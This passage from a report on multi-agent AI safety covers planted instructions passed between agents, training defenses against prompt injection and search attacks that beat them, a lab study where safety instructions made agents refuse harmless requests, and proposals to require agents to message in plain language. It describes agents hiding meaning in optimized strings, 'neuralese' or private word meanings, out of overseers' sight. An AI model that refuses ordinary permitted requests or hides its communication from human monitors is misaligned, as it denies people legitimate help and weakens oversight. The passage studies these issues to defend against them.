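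Requiring more than the reviewer's approval to publish the login page could prevent a lot of harm with little effort. An ordinary test program would also try to log in with an expired password, and block the page if it got in. Comments in the code can't affect the test's result, but the coder must not be able to edit the test, and somebody has to think of expired passwords beforehand. The reviewer would still be the only protection against faults that nobody had anticipated.

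### Training agents to be less trusting

OpenAI concluded after the July incident that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". In August 2026 it said it was building reinforcement learning environments to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but reported no results. If the training works, an agent that reads "GO" should check whether the sender is authorized to give that order.

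Earlier work shows that training can help a lot against planted instructions. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares several defenses on seven kinds of task. On average, attacks succeeded 74.5 percent of the time with no defense and 74.0 percent with a defense that only adds an instruction. The rate fell to 16.5 percent with SecAlign and 8.6 percent with StruQ, which both train the model to ignore commands in the data it processes.

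Jacob and colleagues point out that this kind of training is weaker against an attacker who searches for a way around it. For example, the best search programs in *Claudini* beat a SecAlign-trained model every time.

Distrust can also make agents less helpful. Peigné and colleagues tested this in their simulated chemistry lab, using general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having received a malicious message and handled it safely. Each defense had two versions, and the "active" one also encouraged agents to warn one another. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents strange but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

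| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Only the instructions reduced cooperation, which is the "security tax" in the paper's title. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7 percent of the harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent. The active vaccine prevented the most explosions without measurably reducing cooperation. Its false memories weren't about explosions (one involved a request to send away the lab's microscope), so the agents must have applied the lesson to other kinds of requests.

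These results come from models no newer than GPT-4o, and accepting one odd request is a crude measure of cooperation. The vaccines were only text added to the agents' memories. A developer could presumably train a model on similar examples instead, which might have a more lasting effect.

An agent can only distrust an instruction it recognizes, though, and an optimized string may not contain a recognizable one. Skepticism would help less against such a string than it would have against the recruiters on the July message board.

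Training could also target the sender, by rewarding messages that people can read:

reward = task score + λ × readability score

If an unreadable string raises the coder's task score by 0.5 but lowers its readability score from 0.9 to 0.1, using the string lowers the coder's total reward when the readability weight λ is above 0.625. A KL penalty has a similar but indirect effect. No published work seems to have tested a readability reward for messages between agents. If a judge model gave the readability scores, the coder might learn to fool that judge as well.

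### Should agents have to use plain language?

In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were talking to each other in their own language, called "neuralese" (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*). The concern is that agents could exchange numerical information, which is faster than text but harder for people to monitor (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand*).

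Smith's warning accompanied Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which calls for safety regulation and government testing of the most advanced models. In *Neuralese in plain English*, Baronchelli (2026) explains that Microsoft wants agents to have more autonomy in research and development only if people can monitor them. He quotes the company's draft code of conduct: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". IBTimes UK goes further in its headline, claiming that Microsoft wants the language banned.

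The Trump administration opposes new AI regulation in general because it believes regulation would weaken American companies in their competition with China, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). This position isn't specific to readable messages. Companies that run large groups of agents would have their own reason to resist a rule requiring readable messages, since shorter messages save money and time.

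Requiring agents to write to each other in English may not cost much. Suppose a message takes 100 tokens in English and 20 in an agreed code, and tokens cost $10 per million. Writing a million messages in English would then cost an extra $800. If agents reread each message ten times at the same price, that would add another $8,000. This is a small price for a log that an engineer can read. The delay from longer messages would matter more in emergencies, or in long chains where each agent has to wait for the one before it. Agents that exchange numbers directly might also save much more than agents that only abbreviate their English, so their owners would lose more under the rule.

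A plain-language rule would forbid optimized strings and most private codes, but somebody would have to enforce it, and it would still allow open persuasion and messages hidden in normal prose. Baronchelli adds that agents can give ordinary English words private meanings, as they did with "cold hands" in Emergence World. He recommends comparing agents' words with their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.
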